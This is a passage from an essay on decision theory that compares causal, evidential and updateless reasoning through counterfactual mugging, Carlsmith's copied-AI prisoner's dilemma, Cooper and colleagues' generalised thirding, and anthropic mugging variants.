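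A simulation that has no influence on the forecast doesn't change what CDT recommends either. Suppose the predictor uses the DNA test, and after heads an unconnected hobbyist simulates you hearing the request for $100. You can no longer be sure that the coin landed tails. But paying achieves nothing if you are in the hobbyist's simulation, so a causal agent refuses, because it expects to lose $50 by paying. An evidential agent pays, because if the coin landed heads, its own willingness to pay is evidence that the DNA test marked it as a payer. Uncertainty about the coin is enough to make EDT recommend paying, but CDT recommends it only if the simulated choice also affects the payout.

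An agent may also be able to work out that it is not in a simulation. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and runs a simulation only if the digit is even, telling the simulated agent that it is odd. An agent who can't calculate the digit is in the same position as before, and pays. An agent who calculates it and finds that it is odd knows there was no such simulation, unless the predictor could tamper with the agent's arithmetic. Under CDT, it should then refuse. Paying still looks best from the agent's standpoint before the calculation, provided the predictor can somehow forecast what the agent would do after finding an odd digit.

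The predictor might also simulate the agent in a green room when the real room is blue, as in the earlier example. If an agent who knows this can choose differently in the two rooms, the best policy in advance is to pay in green and refuse in blue, and both CDT and updateless choice recommend it. They disagree if the agent's choices in the two rooms depend on each other, for example because it reasons the same way in both. An updateless agent that takes account of this dependence pays in the blue room, but a causal agent refuses because it knows it isn't the simulation in the green room.

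Cooper and colleagues make the same point with a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins wear shoes of different colours. Each twin knows which one she is, so a twin who follows CDT can't reach the best policy through uncertainty about her identity. To fix this, they allow an agent to give credence to being anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, even something with different observations. That preserves the theorem, but it is no longer ordinary updating, because a twin would have to give credence to being someone whose shoes are a different colour from the ones she can see.

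### A test for being real

A certificate that no simulated agent could have would let a causal agent mislead the predictor, just as differently coloured rooms do. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would pay without the certificate and refuse with it. This policy is worth $5,000 in advance, $50 more than always paying, because the agent collects the reward after heads and never pays the $100.

The simulation would still give the right answer about agents who pay with or without a certificate.

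With a less reliable test, an agent who gets the result "real" can still have reason to pay. Suppose the test always gives this result to a real agent, but also gives it to a simulated agent with probability e. If the predictor simulates only after heads, an agent who gets this result should pay when e × $10,000 is more than $100, that is, when e is more than 1%. A test that catches 98% of simulations therefore does not justify refusing. If the forecast consists only of what the simulated agent does, updateless choice has the same threshold.

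If an agent holds a certificate that no simulation could have, and knows that the predictor is reliably right even about people who hold one, it must conclude that the predictor uses some method other than simulation. Under CDT, the agent should then keep the $100, while under updateless choice it should still pay.

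## Predictors and twins that run no simulation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a dilemma that involves no predictor. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and give you both the same inputs. Each of you can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for yourself. Because you both run the same program on the same inputs, you will make the same choice, so you will either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000.

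CDT recommends defecting and taking the $1,000, because your choice has no effect on the copy's. If you are 99% sure that the copy will defect, cooperating has a causal expected value of $10,000 and defecting has one of $11,000. Carlsmith objects that you should expect the full million from cooperating, not $10,000, because if you cooperate, the copy does too.

### Twins who can tell themselves apart

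Even if you don't know which of the two systems you are, that uncertainty gives you no reason to cooperate, because either way cooperating costs you $1,000 and the million goes to the other system. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation argument worked for agents who cared about the real payout whether or not they were simulated. Here, an agent who cared equally about both systems' money would cooperate even if it knew which one it was, because sending $1,000,000 does more good than taking $1,000. The dilemma arises only for selfish agents, and the simulation argument doesn't give them a reason to cooperate.

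Carlsmith then considers variations in which each system knows which one it is. In one, you have a blue hat and the copy has a red one. In another, the authorities change the copy's values, so that you want to create flourishing utopias and it wants to create paperclips. The two systems' choices may still be strongly correlated, and Carlsmith thinks they should cooperate if the correlation is strong enough. With these prizes, even a weak correlation is enough under EDT, because cooperating is better if it raises the probability that the other system cooperates by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

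He concludes that uncertainty about who you are can't save CDT, and adds that it isn't what persuades him to one-box in Newcomb's problem either. Suppose you played many practice rounds with toy money, and found the closed box full whenever you took it alone and empty whenever you took both. When you faced the real boxes, it would seem obvious that one-boxing leads to the million, and you wouldn't have thought about simulations.

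A causal decision theorist can reply that the practice rounds show a match between choices and predictions, which nobody disputed, and that a feeling of control isn't evidence of a causal link. The twins with hats are harder to deal with, because they have no relevant uncertainty left.

### Positions that depend on the agent's policy

Cooper and colleagues give the fullest reply. They let a causal agent assign credence to being anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and ask whether CDT then permits the ex ante optimal policy.

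They call the things that depend on the agent's policy "dependants". A dependant may be a predictor, a twin, or the agent's own body at the moment of acting. Each has a dependence function F, which gives its behaviour for every policy the agent might have. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the dependant cooperates with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) = p. The function describes what the agent expects the dependant to do if the agent follows a given policy, and the link need not be causal.

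A decision problem then unfolds in steps. The agent's policy fixes the policy of every dependant. At each step, one dependant chooses an act at random according to its policy, and that act, possibly together with chance, determines what happens next. When the process ends, the agent receives a utility that depends only on the outcome.

We can apply this to the twins with hats. Suppose the blue twin expects the red twin to cooperate with the same probability as itself, and gives credence 1/2 to being in each position. Cooperating costs the blue twin $1,000 if it is in its own position and brings the blue twin $1,000,000 if it is in the red twin's. CDT therefore recommends cooperating, by an expected margin of $499,500, just as in Newcomb's problem.

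This calculation requires the blue twin to doubt that it is the one with the blue hat, even though it can see the hat. It also counts only the blue twin's money in both positions. Most twins and predictors are not exact copies, so we need to know how far the method extends before asking whether anyone could believe this.

### Dorothea and Theodora

The main example in Cooper and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason similarly but not identically. Dorothea decides once. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories, and her captors wake her twice to make the same decision. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each twin cares only about her own sentence.

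| Dorothea's utility | Theodora cooperates on both wakings | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea whatever Dorothea does.

In the first version, Theodora is more indecisive than her sister. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

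F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The probability that Theodora cooperates rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when Dorothea always cooperates. Simulations are not mentioned in the story, but Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each waking, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6.

Dorothea can therefore reason as though these simulations existed. There would be six of them, three for each waking, and one real Dorothea, so thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated and 1/7 that she is real.

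If she is one of the simulations, her vote matters only when the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Her cooperation then changes the majority and raises Theodora's probability of cooperating on that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking, which has a probability of F(p), and it is then worth 3. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. So:

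causal advantage of cooperating = 6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

| Dorothea's policy | Ex ante value | Causal advantage of cooperating | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2.08 | −2/7 | Yes |
| Cooperate with probability 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
| Cooperate with probability 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| Always cooperate | 2.08 | −2/7 | No |

CDT permits the best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time, but it also permits the worst, which is to cooperate about 36% of the time. The worst policy is unstable, since an agent who expected to cooperate slightly more often would want to cooperate even more often, and one who expected to cooperate slightly less often would want to defect. Always defecting is more stable, because if all the other simulations defect, a single cooperative vote can't change the majority.

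We should expect this result from Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem, which applies because every instance in the model is now an exact copy. The ex ante value is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Its slope is the causal advantage multiplied by the number of instances, which is seven.

### When a fixed number of simulations can't reproduce the twin

Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists if and only if the dependence function is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients. The polynomial is in the probabilities of the agent's acts, which here are p and 1 − p. Theodora's function passes the test:

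F(p) = 1/6 × (1 − p)³ + 1/2 × p(1 − p)² + 5/2 × p²(1 − p) + 5/6 × p³

The four terms correspond to zero, one, two and three cooperative votes. Each coefficient is the number of ways to get that many votes times the probability that Theodora then cooperates, so the coefficient of the second term is 3 × 1/6. Neither factor can be negative, so a function that needs a negative coefficient can't come from counting votes.

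The polynomial F(p) = 4p(1 − p), for example, fails. A twin with this function always defects if Dorothea's choice is certain, and always cooperates if Dorothea is exactly undecided (p = 1/2). Suppose this twin relied on n simulations of Dorothea. When Dorothea is undecided, there is a 1 in 2ⁿ chance that all n simulations defect. The twin would then have to defect, because she would have the same evidence as if Dorothea always defected. She therefore couldn't be certain to cooperate with an undecided Dorothea.

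The second version of the example has no exact model. Dorothea takes a medicine that leaves her reasoning intact with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes her choose at random. If she would cooperate with probability p without it, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both wakings with this same overall probability, so on each waking

F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

A square root isn't a polynomial, but the best policy is still easy to find. The ex ante value is 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea should intend to cooperate for certain.

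We can recover this answer by using more and more simulations. Suppose that Theodora runs N simulations on each waking and applies F to the share that cooperate. If F is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, then as N grows her behaviour gets as close as we like to the original function. For every N, CDT with thirding permits the best policies in the approximate problem, and these approach the best policies in the original problem as N grows.

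With 1,000 simulations per waking, Dorothea should be about 99.95% sure that she is one of them. Each simulation has a tiny effect on Theodora, but their large number makes up for it, and cooperating still has a small causal advantage of about 0.8/(2N + 1), where N is the number of simulations per waking.

The method also has a technical weakness, which is that almost any policy can be the limit of a series of ratifiable ones if the approximations are chosen suitably. An approximation can stay close to the original function and still have small ripples, and a policy at the top or bottom of a ripple may be ratifiable. The ex ante optimal policies meet a stronger condition, since some ratifiable policies approach them for every series of approximations. But Cooper and colleagues don't say exactly which other policies meet it.

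The next method avoids the problem by not trying to match the whole function. A causal agent considers only single deviations from the policy it expects to follow, so its model needs to be accurate only for small changes to that policy. Such a local model exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable at that policy, meaning that it has a well-defined slope there. The model may differ from one policy to another. Dorothea has to regard her policy as evidence about which simulations Theodora runs, without thinking that it causes Theodora to run them.

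Suppose that Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain. One simulation per waking is then enough. If the simulation cooperates, Theodora cooperates with a probability of about 0.949, and if it defects, with a probability of about 0.527. Dorothea's credence in being one of the two simulations is 2/3. Her causal advantage from cooperating is

⅔ × 3 × 0.949 × 0.422 − ⅓ × 2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

The factor 0.422 is the difference her vote makes to Theodora on one waking, and 0.949 is the probability that Theodora cooperates on the other. The factor 0.8 accounts for the medicine sometimes overriding Dorothea's choice. Cooperating for certain is therefore ratifiable.

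### Weighting each dependant by its response

The last construction does without simulations altogether. Cooper and colleagues call it "generalised generalised thirding", because "generalised thirding" is already a name for thirding. An agent using it assigns each dependant a weight that reflects how strongly the dependant responds to changes in the agent's policy:

credence in being at step s = (weight of the dependant at s × expected number of times s occurs) ÷ (the sum of such products over all steps)

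If the agent shifts its policy slightly towards some act, the dependant's policy shifts towards some target policy. The dependant's weight is the speed of this shift relative to the agent's own. An exact copy can have a weight of 1, with the act itself as its target. A dependant that doesn't respond at all can have a weight of 0, so the agent gives no credence to being it. When the agent supposes it is a given dependant, it treats each act as making that dependant follow the corresponding target policy.

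Take the 75% accurate predictor again, but with no coin and no simulation. It fills the closed box with a probability of 0.25 + 0.5p if the agent one-boxes with probability p. We can give the predictor a weight of 1, and let its targets be to fill the box with a probability of 0.75 for one-boxing and 0.25 for two-boxing. The agent then has a credence of 1/2 in being the predictor. If the full box holds G dollars, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

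½ × ½ × G − ½ × $1,000 = (G − $2,000)/4

It one-boxes when G is above $2,000, which is also the ex ante threshold.

For any differentiable dependence function, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with these credences if and only if ex ante value has no positive slope at that policy in the direction of any act. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition. If a local or exact simulation model exists, each dependant's weight can be the number of simulations it runs, which gives the same credences as before.

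In the second version of the twins' dilemma, we can give Dorothea a weight of 1 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence in being her is 4/5. (Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea, which makes it 5/6, but under their definition that weight is correct only if she cooperates half the time. The recommendation is the same.)

| Model, if Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain | Credence in being Theodora or one of her simulations | Causal advantage of cooperating |
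|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations per waking | 99.95% | 0.0004 |
| Local model with one simulation per waking | 67% | 0.27 |
| Weights of 1 and 2, no simulations | 80% | 0.16 |

The causal advantage multiplied by the total weight is 0.8 in each row, which is the slope of the ex ante value.

### Poisoned wine and other failures

All of these methods require a dependence function without jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that every reasonable rule for self-locating belief needs this requirement. In their example, an agent has a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor worked out whether the agent's probability of drinking it was above zero, and poisoned the wine if so. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100.

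The best policy is never to drink, since any other policy guarantees that the wine is poisoned. But suppose the agent expects to follow it. If the agent is in the predictor's position, its choice makes no difference, because nobody will drink the wine. If it is in its own position, the wine is good, and drinking it would be a gain. So the agent wants to drink, and the best policy isn't ratifiable.

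The theorem is that no rule for self-locating belief that is *faithful* and not *fanciful* always makes the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. A rule is faithful if an agent who follows it gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and thinks that choosing an act in that copy's position makes the copy more likely to perform the act. A rule is fanciful if the agent sometimes gives credence to a situation that has no chance of arising under its policy. Generalised generalised thirding is faithful and not fanciful, but it doesn't apply to functions with jumps.

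A fanciful rule could stop the agent from drinking by making it worry about poison that its own policy rules out, but permitting fanciful beliefs doesn't solve the general problem. Cooper and colleagues consider dependence functions shaped like a staircase, which approach an exact copy as the steps get smaller. A rule for belief shouldn't depend on what the agent wants, and a rule that permits the best policy whatever the agent wants must make the agent think that its act has no effect on its dependants. Every policy that mixes the two acts is then ratifiable, so CDT gives no guidance about which to choose.

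The wine example depends on a predictor who can detect any probability of drinking, however small. If the predictor instead ran 1,000 simulations and poisoned the wine if the agent drank in any of them, the dependence function would be a polynomial with an exact model. The best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 200,000, and that policy would be ratifiable. The impossibility theorem may therefore matter little for predictors who must learn about the agent from a limited sample of its behaviour.

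A predictor who reads the agent's program might work out its probabilities without sampling. Even then, an agent who imagines being the predictor can go wrong by thinking, as may seem natural, that it passes on its whole policy and not just one act. In one game, a seller offers either of two boxes for $1. The predictor puts $3 in the box it forecasts that the agent won't buy. If it forecasts no purchase, it puts the money in a box at random, and if it forecasts that the agent will randomise, it leaves both boxes empty. It behaves as if it ran four simulations and forecast a definite act only when all four agreed. The best policy is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time and to choose the same box in about 79% of those purchases. An agent who thought that it passed on its whole policy would want to buy, for certain, the box that this policy buys less often. It can stick to the best policy if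 it considers only the effect of one act in one of the four simulations.

The remaining assumption is that dependants randomise independently of each other. This matters in a simpler version of the game, where the predictor runs one simulation, puts $3 in the box that the simulated agent doesn't buy, and chooses a box at random if it buys neither. If the two instances can toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which is ratifiable and makes an average profit of $0.50. If they always make the same choice, they can never buy the full box, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But an agent who expects to buy nothing thinks that each box contains $1.50 on average, so it wants to buy one if it is the real instance. Cooper and colleagues show that starting with different beliefs about its own choice doesn't solve this problem, as long as the agent gives some credence to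 being the real instance.

Carlsmith's deterministic twins also always make the same choice, but the assumption does no harm there because the effects of their two choices add up. The blue twin gains $1,000,000 if the red twin cooperates, plus $1,000 if the blue twin itself defects, so only the probability of each choice matters, not whether the two coincide. In the seller's game, by contrast, the value of buying a box depends on what the other instance does.

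### Is this a belief?

The constructions work mathematically, but they help CDT only if the agent can reasonably hold the credences they require. Cooper and colleagues give three reasons to let an agent think it might be something with different observations. First, CDT may otherwise rule out the ex ante optimal policy, as it does for the twins with differently coloured shoes. Second, they don't want to assume any particular mechanism behind the dependence. Third, a predictor may simulate the agent several times, with a different observation each time, so the prediction may not correspond to any single observation.

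A causal agent might want such beliefs because CDT would otherwise miss the best policy, but that isn't evidence that they are true. Doubts about the mechanism, or about what a simulation would observe, give the beliefs some support when the agent doesn't know the predictor's methods. They give much less support in the case of the twin with the blue hat, which knows that the other system has a red hat and can see that its own is blue. If this twin still says that it has a credence of 1/2 in being the other system, it isn't using "credence" as Elga did when he asked what Sleeping Beauty should believe on waking, because Beauty couldn't tell her wakings apart.

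The agent must also keep its own goals in every position it thinks it might occupy. In the earlier example, the hospital's supporter took both boxes because it would gain nothing for the hospital if it was the simulation. With the new credences it takes one box. Either agent may be the simulation, and each world contains both agents, so there are four positions, and the supporter gives each a credence of 1/4. One-boxing brings the hospital $1,000,000 if the supporter is in the shelter supporter's position inside the simulation, costs the hospital $1,000 if the supporter is itself and real, and makes no difference to the hospital in the other two positions. The expected gain is $249,750. But this result requires the supporter to suppose that it might be the shelter's supporter and still want the money to go to the hospital, and no agent in the example has that combination of position and goal.

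The method also fails to fix the credences. For the 75% accurate predictor, a weight of 1 gave a credence of 1/2 in being the predictor. If the agent expects to one-box, a weight of 2/3 is also allowed, which makes the targets 0.75 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing and the credence 2/5. In the version with a coin, thirding gave a credence of 1/3 in being simulated. The agent one-boxes above $2,000 in all three cases. When there really are simulations, the agent's credence is right or wrong depending on how many there are. Without them, the agent can offset a higher credence with a smaller effect, and no evidence could show which combination is correct.

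We also cannot always interpret a weight as a number of hidden simulations. Cooper and colleagues give a dependence function that allows a weight of 2 at a certain policy, but no local model with an average of two or fewer simulations reproduces that function.

The beliefs also conflict when both twins use the method. In the first version of her dilemma, Dorothea reasons as if Theodora decided by running simulations of her. Theodora could also reason as if Dorothea decided by simulating Theodora. If both were true, each twin would have to finish simulating the other before she could decide, and neither would ever finish. Both twins can still use the model to calculate what to do, even though at least one of them must be wrong about how the other decides.

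This suggests that, without real simulations, the credences are a calculating device. The agent puts in a dependence function that already contains its evidence about the twin or predictor. The weights then ensure that CDT's sum has the same sign as the slope of the ex ante value, which counts evidential links as well as causal ones. Cooper and colleagues say they aim to find beliefs that justify good policies, as well as the policies themselves. For the beliefs to justify a policy, the agent would need a reason to hold them other than the policies they lead to. The view that an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does would be such a reason, but it covers only exact matches, so it doesn't explain why Dorothea should be 6/7 sure that she is part of a sister who merely resembles her.

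The device doesn't fully reproduce evidential reasoning either. If Dorothea compared whole policies and treated each as evidence about Theodora, she would choose to cooperate 88% of the time. But as a causal agent with modified credences, she may also settle on defecting with certainty.

### One decision with two effects

Other writers change what the agent's decision affects rather than the agent's beliefs about who it is. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should one-box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Cooper and colleagues interpret both proposals as letting the decision influence the prediction as well as the physical act.

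An agent of this kind doesn't need to divide its credence among positions. The blue twin can be certain that it has a blue hat and still cooperate, if its decision also determines what the red twin does. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, such an agent counts the full $999,000 advantage of one-boxing, while a causal agent that may be a simulation counts only half of it.

The difference affects the recommendation when the effects aren't additive. In the earlier case where the predictor required two simulated agents to one-box, a causal agent could get stuck two-boxing. An agent who decides for all three instances at once compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. If Dorothea's decision determined Theodora's policy through F, Dorothea would likewise compare 2.19 with 2.08 and never settle for defection.

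Carlsmith calls the control that each twin has over the other a kind of magic. *notes on can you control the past*, which consists of comments addressed to him, attributes this impression to a faulty framing of the situation. One alternative is to identify the agent with the algorithm that both systems run. The algorithm then controls both systems in the ordinary way, and neither system has to control the other from a distance.

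This avoids strange beliefs about identity, but it requires the agent to make sense of a strange supposition. If the deterministic program will in fact defect, then to evaluate cooperating it must consider what would happen if a mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have. That is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the twin would still defect. Supporters of the approach therefore need to explain which other facts would change along with the output. To calculate the weights in generalised generalised thirding, an agent needs only the slope of the dependence function near the policy it actually follows. But Cooper and colleagues take that function as given, and an agent would still have to work out how its twin would respond to small changes in the agent's policy.

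The two approaches can also differ on which links matter. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, and smoking is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does better than EDT here and better than CDT in Newcomb's problem. Choosing to smoke doesn't cause the lesion, and the lesion doesn't calculate what the agent will decide.

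Nothing in the definition of a dependant excludes the lesion. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and that cancer, which the lesion always causes, is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The agent thinks that it has a 20% chance of having the lesion if it chooses to smoke and a 10% chance if it doesn't. With a weight of 1 for the lesion, the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to being in the lesion's position, where smoking raises the chance of cancer by ten percentage points. Smoking then has an expected value of

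½ × $1,000 − ½ × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = −$49,500

So the agent doesn't smoke, although CDT with ordinary beliefs would recommend smoking. Defenders of EDT often reply that an agent who already knows how much it wants to smoke learns nothing about the lesion from its choice. If so, the dependence function is flat, the lesion can have a weight of zero, and the agent smokes. A causal decision theorist who doesn't want to rely on this reply could limit the dependants to things that work out what the agent will choose. The agent would then smoke in every version, but it would also go back to taking both boxes when the predictor works from its genes.

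## Anthropic mugging: when every copy prefers what all had ruled out

In an anthropic mugging, each copy of an agent updates on what it sees and comes to prefer an option that all of them would have ruled out beforehand. The copies may do badly as a group even if they all want the same outcome and reason correctly from their evidence.

### Eighteen green rooms or two

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Outlawing Anthropics*, uses an unknown binary digit of π as a coin. Twenty copies of the agent wake up. If the digit is 1 ("heads"), 18 wake in green rooms and 2 in red. If it is 0 ("tails"), 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter offers a deal to every copy in a green room. If they all agree, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The copies care about one another's money as much as their own.

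The deal brings the copies 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 after heads, and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 after tails. Its expected value depends on when the agent evaluates it:

before the experiment: ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20

in a green room: 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

The credence is 90% because nine in ten of the possible green-room copies wake after heads. Thirders accept this figure. So do halfers who first divide their credence among all twenty copies and then update on the room's colour, because there are twenty copies however the coin lands. Only double halfers stay at 50%, since somebody wakes in a green room either way.

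Yudkowsky at first suspected that the conflict came from counting the copies' gains twice, so he constructed a version in which the copies gain nothing for themselves and the agent wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. The deal creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails, so its expected value is −1 paperclip in advance and +0.6 for a copy in a green room. He concluded that an agent that foresaw this would change itself to stop updating on such evidence. He was reluctant to give up anthropic reasoning altogether, because an agent without it seems to have no grounds for denying that it is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed briefly by chance fluctuations of matter.

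### Which agents accept the deal

The $5.60 calculation assumes that all the green-room copies give the same answer. An evidential agent makes this assumption, so EDT with thirding accepts the deal. EDT with double halfing also makes it but keeps the credence at 50%, which gives −$20, so it refuses.

A causal agent takes the others' answers as given. Suppose that each green-room copy agrees with probability p, independently of the rest. The deal then goes through with probability p¹⁸ after heads and p² after tails, so the ex ante value in dollars is

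½ × 12 × p¹⁸ − ½ × 52 × p² = 6p¹⁸ − 26p²

The slope of this value is 108p¹⁷ − 52p. At p = 1 the slope is +56, so no copy gains by switching to refusal, and always agreeing is ratifiable for a causal thirder. At p = 0 the slope is zero, because a single copy that agreed would change nothing while the others refused. Always refusing is therefore ratifiable too, and it is the best policy, with a value of $0.

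The expected number of green-room copies is 10, so a slope of 56 means that agreeing has a causal advantage of $5.60 for each copy. A copy that expects the others to agree can reach Yudkowsky's figure without evidential reasoning, because its own refusal would cancel the whole deal. Its agreement therefore causes a gain of $12 after heads and a loss of $52 after tails.

Whether a causal thirder falls for the mugging therefore depends on what it expects its copies to do. If it thinks each of the others decides independently, agreeing is better only if each is more than about 95.5% likely to agree. The deal needs 17 others to agree after heads but only one after tails, so occasional independent mistakes mostly produce the bad outcome.

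But exact copies are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose a copy thinks that the others will either all agree or all refuse. Agreeing then gains $5.60 if they agree and costs nothing if they refuse, so it is the better choice however small the chance that they agree. To help causal agents coordinate, Yudkowsky suggested that everyone lose $50 if the answers conflict. This makes refusing much more secure, because agreeing is then better only if a copy is at least 49.9% sure that the others will agree.

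### When one copy answers for all

The experimenter might instead ask all the green-room copies but act on only one of their answers, chosen at random. A copy's answer then counts with probability 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails. For a causal thirder, agreeing is worth

0.9 × 1/18 × $12 − 0.1 × ½ × $52 = −$2

It refuses regardless of what it expects the other copies to do. With an expected 10 copies in green rooms, the total is −$20, which is the ex ante value. EDT with thirding still agrees, because it assumes that the copy whose answer counts will give the same answer.

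If the experimenter approaches only the chosen copy, EDT with thirding refuses too. Exactly one copy hears the question whether the coin lands heads or tails, so a copy that hears it should return to a credence of 50%. A contributor to the thread *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* makes this point, arguing that there would be no paradox if the experimenter picked one person at random to ask.

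Another of Yudkowsky's readers considers what happens if each green-room copy has its own deal, so that there are 18 deals after heads and 2 after tails. The expected value in advance is then ½ × 18 × $12 − ½ × 2 × $52 = +$56, and each copy is right to value its own deal at $5.60. The reader concludes that copies who accept the original deal are treating one shared deal as if each of them had a separate one.

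| | One deal, all must agree | One deal, a random answer counts | A separate deal for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in advance | refuse | refuse | agree |
| CDT with thirding | either | refuse | agree |
| CDT with double halfing | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| EDT with thirding | agree | agree | agree |
| EDT with double halfing | refuse | refuse | agree |

The causal double halfer avoids the mugging only because it undervalues every deal that pays off in the world with more copies, and it also turns down the separate deals. Only EDT with double halfing is right in all three columns.

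### Shares of responsibility

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy might count only its share of the responsibility. In the paperclip version, a copy would be one-eighteenth responsible for creating one paperclip after heads, and half responsible for destroying three after tails. The deal is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × ½ × 3 = −0.1 paperclips to each copy, so the copies refuse. Yudkowsky initially found Bostrom's suggestion distasteful.

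When a random copy's answer counts, CDT yields the same shares without a principle of responsibility, because each share is the chance that a copy's answer will matter. This doesn't work if all the copies must agree. A copy that expects the others to agree can decide the whole outcome, and under CDT it has no reason to count only an eighteenth of what its refusal would prevent. Bostrom's rule would then have to come from a view about how to divide credit for joint action.

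The difference is more dramatic in a version from *SUDT*, Benja Fallenstein's forum post about simple updateless decision theory. In this toy model of updateless choice, a policy assigns an act to each situation where the agent may have to decide, and the prior probabilities of the possible worlds never change.

In the case the post calls "Eliezer's anthropic mugging", there are a million copies, and a coin has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. If it lands tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest wake in red rooms. The copies in green rooms choose "heads" or "tails". Humanity gets a very good future if the choice matches the coin and is wiped out otherwise.

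Simple updateless decision theory recommends "tails", which succeeds 99.9% of the time. But the expected number of green-room copies is 1,000 from heads and 0.999 from tails. A thirder who wakes in a green room is therefore about 99.9% sure the coin landed heads. An evidential thirder then chooses "heads", a policy that destroys humanity 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose one randomly chosen green-room copy decides. A causal thirder is just as sure of heads, but its choice has a one-in-a-million chance of counting if the coin landed heads and is certain to count if the coin landed tails.

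chance that choosing "heads" secures the good future: 0.999 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.000001

chance that choosing "tails" does so: 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

"Tails" is about a thousand times better, so the causal thirder makes the updateless choice while remaining almost certain that the coin landed heads.

A reader of Fallenstein's post objects along these lines that updating needn't lead a copy to choose "heads", because the copy is "only 1/1000 responsible" for the decision. The idea works, but the fraction should be one in a million. With 1/1000, the two choices would be almost equally good, with "heads" very slightly better.

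If the good future after heads requires all million copies to choose "heads", a causal thirder can again choose either answer. A copy that expects the others to choose independently should pick "heads" only if each of them is more than about 99.9993% likely to pick it. But if it expects them all to make the same choice, a 0.1% chance that they choose "heads" is enough.

### The same problem with different people

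The problem doesn't require copies. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Psy-Kosh describes twenty people who can discuss their strategy in advance. Each draws a marble, without putting it back, from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. Everyone with a green marble must decide whether to accept the deal, and it goes through only if they all agree. By ordinary probability theory, someone who draws a green marble should be 90% sure that most of the marbles were green. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point.

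*Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?* gives a simpler version. Ten people want to help children in Africa. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them do. The deciders learn that they are deciders but not how many others there are, and each says "yea" or "nay".

| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
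| All deciders say yea | $100 donated | $1,000 donated |
| All deciders say nay | $700 donated | $700 donated |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 donated |

In advance, yea is worth $550 and nay $700. Someone who learns they are a decider should be 90% confident of tails, which makes yea worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910 if all the deciders say it. The post's question is which answer is right, and it requires anyone who favours nay to find the mistake in the argument for yea.

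A common reply is that the $910 figure depends on an assumption about what the other deciders will say. An evidential decider can justify that assumption if she thinks they all reason as she does. A causal decider has to start from what she expects the others to say. If she thinks they will all give the same answer, yea is better for her when the probability that they will say yea is above about 45%. Both answers are therefore ratifiable, and people who have agreed on nay have no reason to break the agreement.

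One commenter restores the original ranking by dividing each donation among the deciders, which is Bostrom's suggestion applied to different people. A decider's expected share is 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 if everyone says yea, and 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140 if everyone says nay.

The deciders know who they are, so the conflict doesn't depend on thirding or any other rule for self-locating belief. It arises only if they care about the donation whether or not they get to decide. If each person valued it only when she was a decider, yea would be worth 0.45 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100 = $455 to her in advance and nay would be worth $350, and learning that she was a decider would not change her preference.

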